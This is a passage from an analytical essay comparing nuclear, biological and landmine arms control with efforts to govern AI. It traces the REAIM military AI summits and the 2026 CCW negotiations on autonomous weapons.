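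The NPT's members have long argued over its terms. An Indian minister, Jaswant Singh, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The NPT's latest review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to a Jiji Press report, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, 150 countries supported a resolution urging the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate on disarmament. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

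The United States and China could make a similar bargain over the most capable AI models, keeping their own and stopping anyone else from building them. They might prefer this to a halt that also applied to them. But other governments have waited more than 50 years for nuclear disarmament, so they would have good reason to ask for their benefits in advance.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies the same rules to all its members. It forbids them to develop, make or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Members had to destroy their stocks within nine months after the convention took effect in 1975. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a country with nuclear weapons, and Britain had already proposed a ban.

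Nobody checks that members of the Biological Weapons Convention comply with it. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the convention took effect, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992.

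Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme's Biopreparat agency, moved to the United States and later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. As far as anyone knows, they weren't, but without inspections they had no convincing way to prove it. A promise nobody can check may therefore fail even if one side keeps it, because the other side assumes it has been broken.

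Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials thought the inspections wouldn't catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The same trade-off between openness and secrecy makes AI agreements hard to check.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has some value, because hardly any government now openly defends biological weapons. But it is a bad model for a pledge that states would be strongly tempted to break, such as a secret limit on their own military AI.

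### Where AI is different

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes and the navies of the Cold War, so a leader who signed an agreement could order the people involved to obey it. But companies build most advanced AI, so a president who promises that they will report accidents or stop a training run needs a law or a contract to make them do it.

Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium containing less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb usually needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. No similar measurement can show whether an AI model is for civilian or military use.

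Nuclear limits also stay useful for a long time. International inspectors treat about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they can use the same figure for decades. A limit on training compute would start to go out of date within a year.

Copying is perhaps the biggest difference. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes, which makes a file of two terabytes. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy it in:

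(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

If someone stole an AI model by copying it, the owner would still have the original, so nothing would be missing from an inventory. A thief who steals uranium has to physically carry it away, which leaves less of it behind.

People who think governments can control AI the way they control nuclear material argue that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and that large data centres are hard to hide. In this respect AI is easier to control than biological weapons, because making those takes only equipment that many drug companies own.

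This is a good reply for large training runs, though not for models that thieves have already copied. Baker and colleagues borrow two useful ideas from nuclear practice. They suggest that governments could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate with checks, so even a blocked inspection would provide information. They also note that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used its chips, it might no longer need to ban sales to whole countries. Access to chips could then reward China for accepting checks, as the NPT gives its members access to civilian nuclear technology.

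### Summits on military AI

Governments have also been negotiating about military AI, and those talks were about security from the start. If security makes agreement easier, they should have gone better than the talks on civilian AI.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the first of which was held in The Hague in February 2023. The United States used that summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Neither the declaration nor the texts from the summits are legally binding.

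| Text | Countries that endorsed it | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No | No |

The Hague text placed few demands on countries. It invited them to develop national strategies and principles for military AI, which both the United States and China could accept. The organisers hadn't invited Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, so its absence isn't evidence of its views on military AI. Israel attended but did not sign.

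The Political Declaration is more practical. Its supporters promise to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, test systems thoroughly and train the people who use them. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of this was already American policy, so Washington had to change little, and most of the countries that joined were American allies or partners.

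Many of the provisions in these military texts are AI safety measures. Armies want weapons that work as intended and stop when told to. A government that dislikes civilian safety rules may accept similar rules for military AI because a malfunction could harm its own soldiers.

The Seoul summit produced a more specific text. It called for preventing AI from helping terrorists and others acquire weapons of mass destruction, and for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. China took part in the summit but didn't endorse the text. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a sentence on human control that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

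China didn't explain its refusal in detail, so nobody can be sure that the nuclear wording was the reason. But China had again declined to sign despite a shared fear of terrorists, as it had with the ministers' statement at the civilian summit in Seoul four months earlier.

In A Coruña, Spain, the sponsors offered 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed them, but this time the United States also stayed out. Some delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to fall behind Russia and China.

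Later that month, both the United States and China signed the civilian declaration in New Delhi. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the New Delhi text required almost nothing. But military security wasn't enough to get the two leading powers to agree, even to principles that nobody could enforce. Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in April 2027.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

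The talks on autonomous weapons are older and more ambitious. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines these as weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Someone who switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone doesn't count if the pilot selects the targets and decides when to attack.

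Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. It has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol. Members last banned a new type of weapon in 1995, when they outlawed lasers designed to blind people. Few armies depended on such lasers, so they lost little by giving them up. Autonomy is much more useful to an army, because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

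In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of experts to formulate parts of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair then revised a draft from one session to the next. Forty-two countries said in September 2025 that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and more than 70 said so a year later.

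The experts adopted a report by consensus in September 2026, but only after it had been weakened. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told a forum in New York that the report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

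### Who wanted a treaty

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other organisations asked for a mandate to negotiate one within a year.

Most countries wanted binding rules, but counts vary. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' figures of 130 in favour and about a dozen against. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* gives Reuters' count of around 100 in favour at the conference. In October, 163 states had voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an "instrument", a term that can also cover non-binding texts.

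The opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covered these weapons, according to The Insider (2026).

Reports disagree about where France and Germany stood. WGCU listed them among the countries asking for a strict timetable for binding rules, while RBC-Ukraine, citing the *Guardian*, put them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey in favour of a non-binding text. Either way, opposition or reluctance to binding rules wasn't limited to governments that dislike international law in general. All six countries have substantial arms industries.

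China was open to a new protocol, according to the *Guardian*, but the ban it proposed in 2022 was narrow. It covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once launched and that could evolve beyond what people expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

### How the mandate shrank

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day and demanded limits on the participation of the European Union and campaign groups. These disputes also prevented members from reviewing how well they were carrying out the existing convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

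Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of how the proposed mandate changed. Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The text then went through several versions:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
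- On Friday afternoon the text called for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night this became an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft told members to negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions".
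- By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports support the main point. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Sources disagree more about the role of the United States. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, while diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks and that the United States had looked for a way to consensus.

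The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a treaty was still open. A diplomat quoted in CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said the military powers had imposed many obstacles, but that a protocol "remains a possibility". That is true, but Russia or the United States could block it again in 2028.

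The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear mandate for a binding treaty. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Compliance with such a treaty would be hard to verify, because a software update could change a drone that needs human permission to attack into one that doesn't.

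### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could move the talks outside the CCW, as frustrated governments did with landmines before agreeing on a ban in 1997. The United States never joined that treaty, but over time it stopped laying the mines and reduced its stocks, as WGCU points out. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly influence armies whose governments refused to sign.

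The landmine treaty also shows how vulnerable such an agreement is when a powerful neighbour of its members stays outside. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Countries near Russia would probably be even more reluctant to give up autonomous drones, which may matter more in a modern war than mines do.

A treaty that the military powers did not join could still make autonomous weapons less respectable and discourage companies in member countries from making them. But it could not assure the United States, Russia or China that its rivals had stopped, which is what each would most want to know before stopping itself.

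### Why a security subject did not bring rivals together

Supporters of security agreements could object that these talks are a poor test of their case. Campaigners usually present autonomous weapons as a danger to civilians and want governments to restrict their own armies. Rival governments might unite against terrorists but still refuse to give up useful weapons.

But the major powers at the Geneva talks had a shared enemy too. Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people, according to Anews. The major powers still didn't unite to prevent it. The NPT's founders could keep their own nuclear weapons and deny them to others by monitoring a rare material. But most proposals on autonomous weapons would restrict the major powers as well, and a terrorist can build a crude autonomous weapon from a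 commercial drone.

The military talks are evidence against the broad claim that security brings rivals together, but not against narrower agreements on terrorists or accidents. The major powers supported the vaguest text, in The Hague, and have mostly avoided the more demanding ones since. The 1972 naval agreement worked better because it removed a danger neither side wanted and didn't require them to give up anything they valued.

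The number of countries negotiating may matter as well. On 19 November, during the Geneva conference, Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen that people should be involved in military decisions. American delegates told the conference that the two leaders had discussed human control, according to RBC-Ukraine, but still opposed a binding treaty. In talks with China alone, the United States can get a promise from the rival it worries about most without having to define "involved". In Geneva it would have to agree on a definition with 127 other governments and then put it into law.
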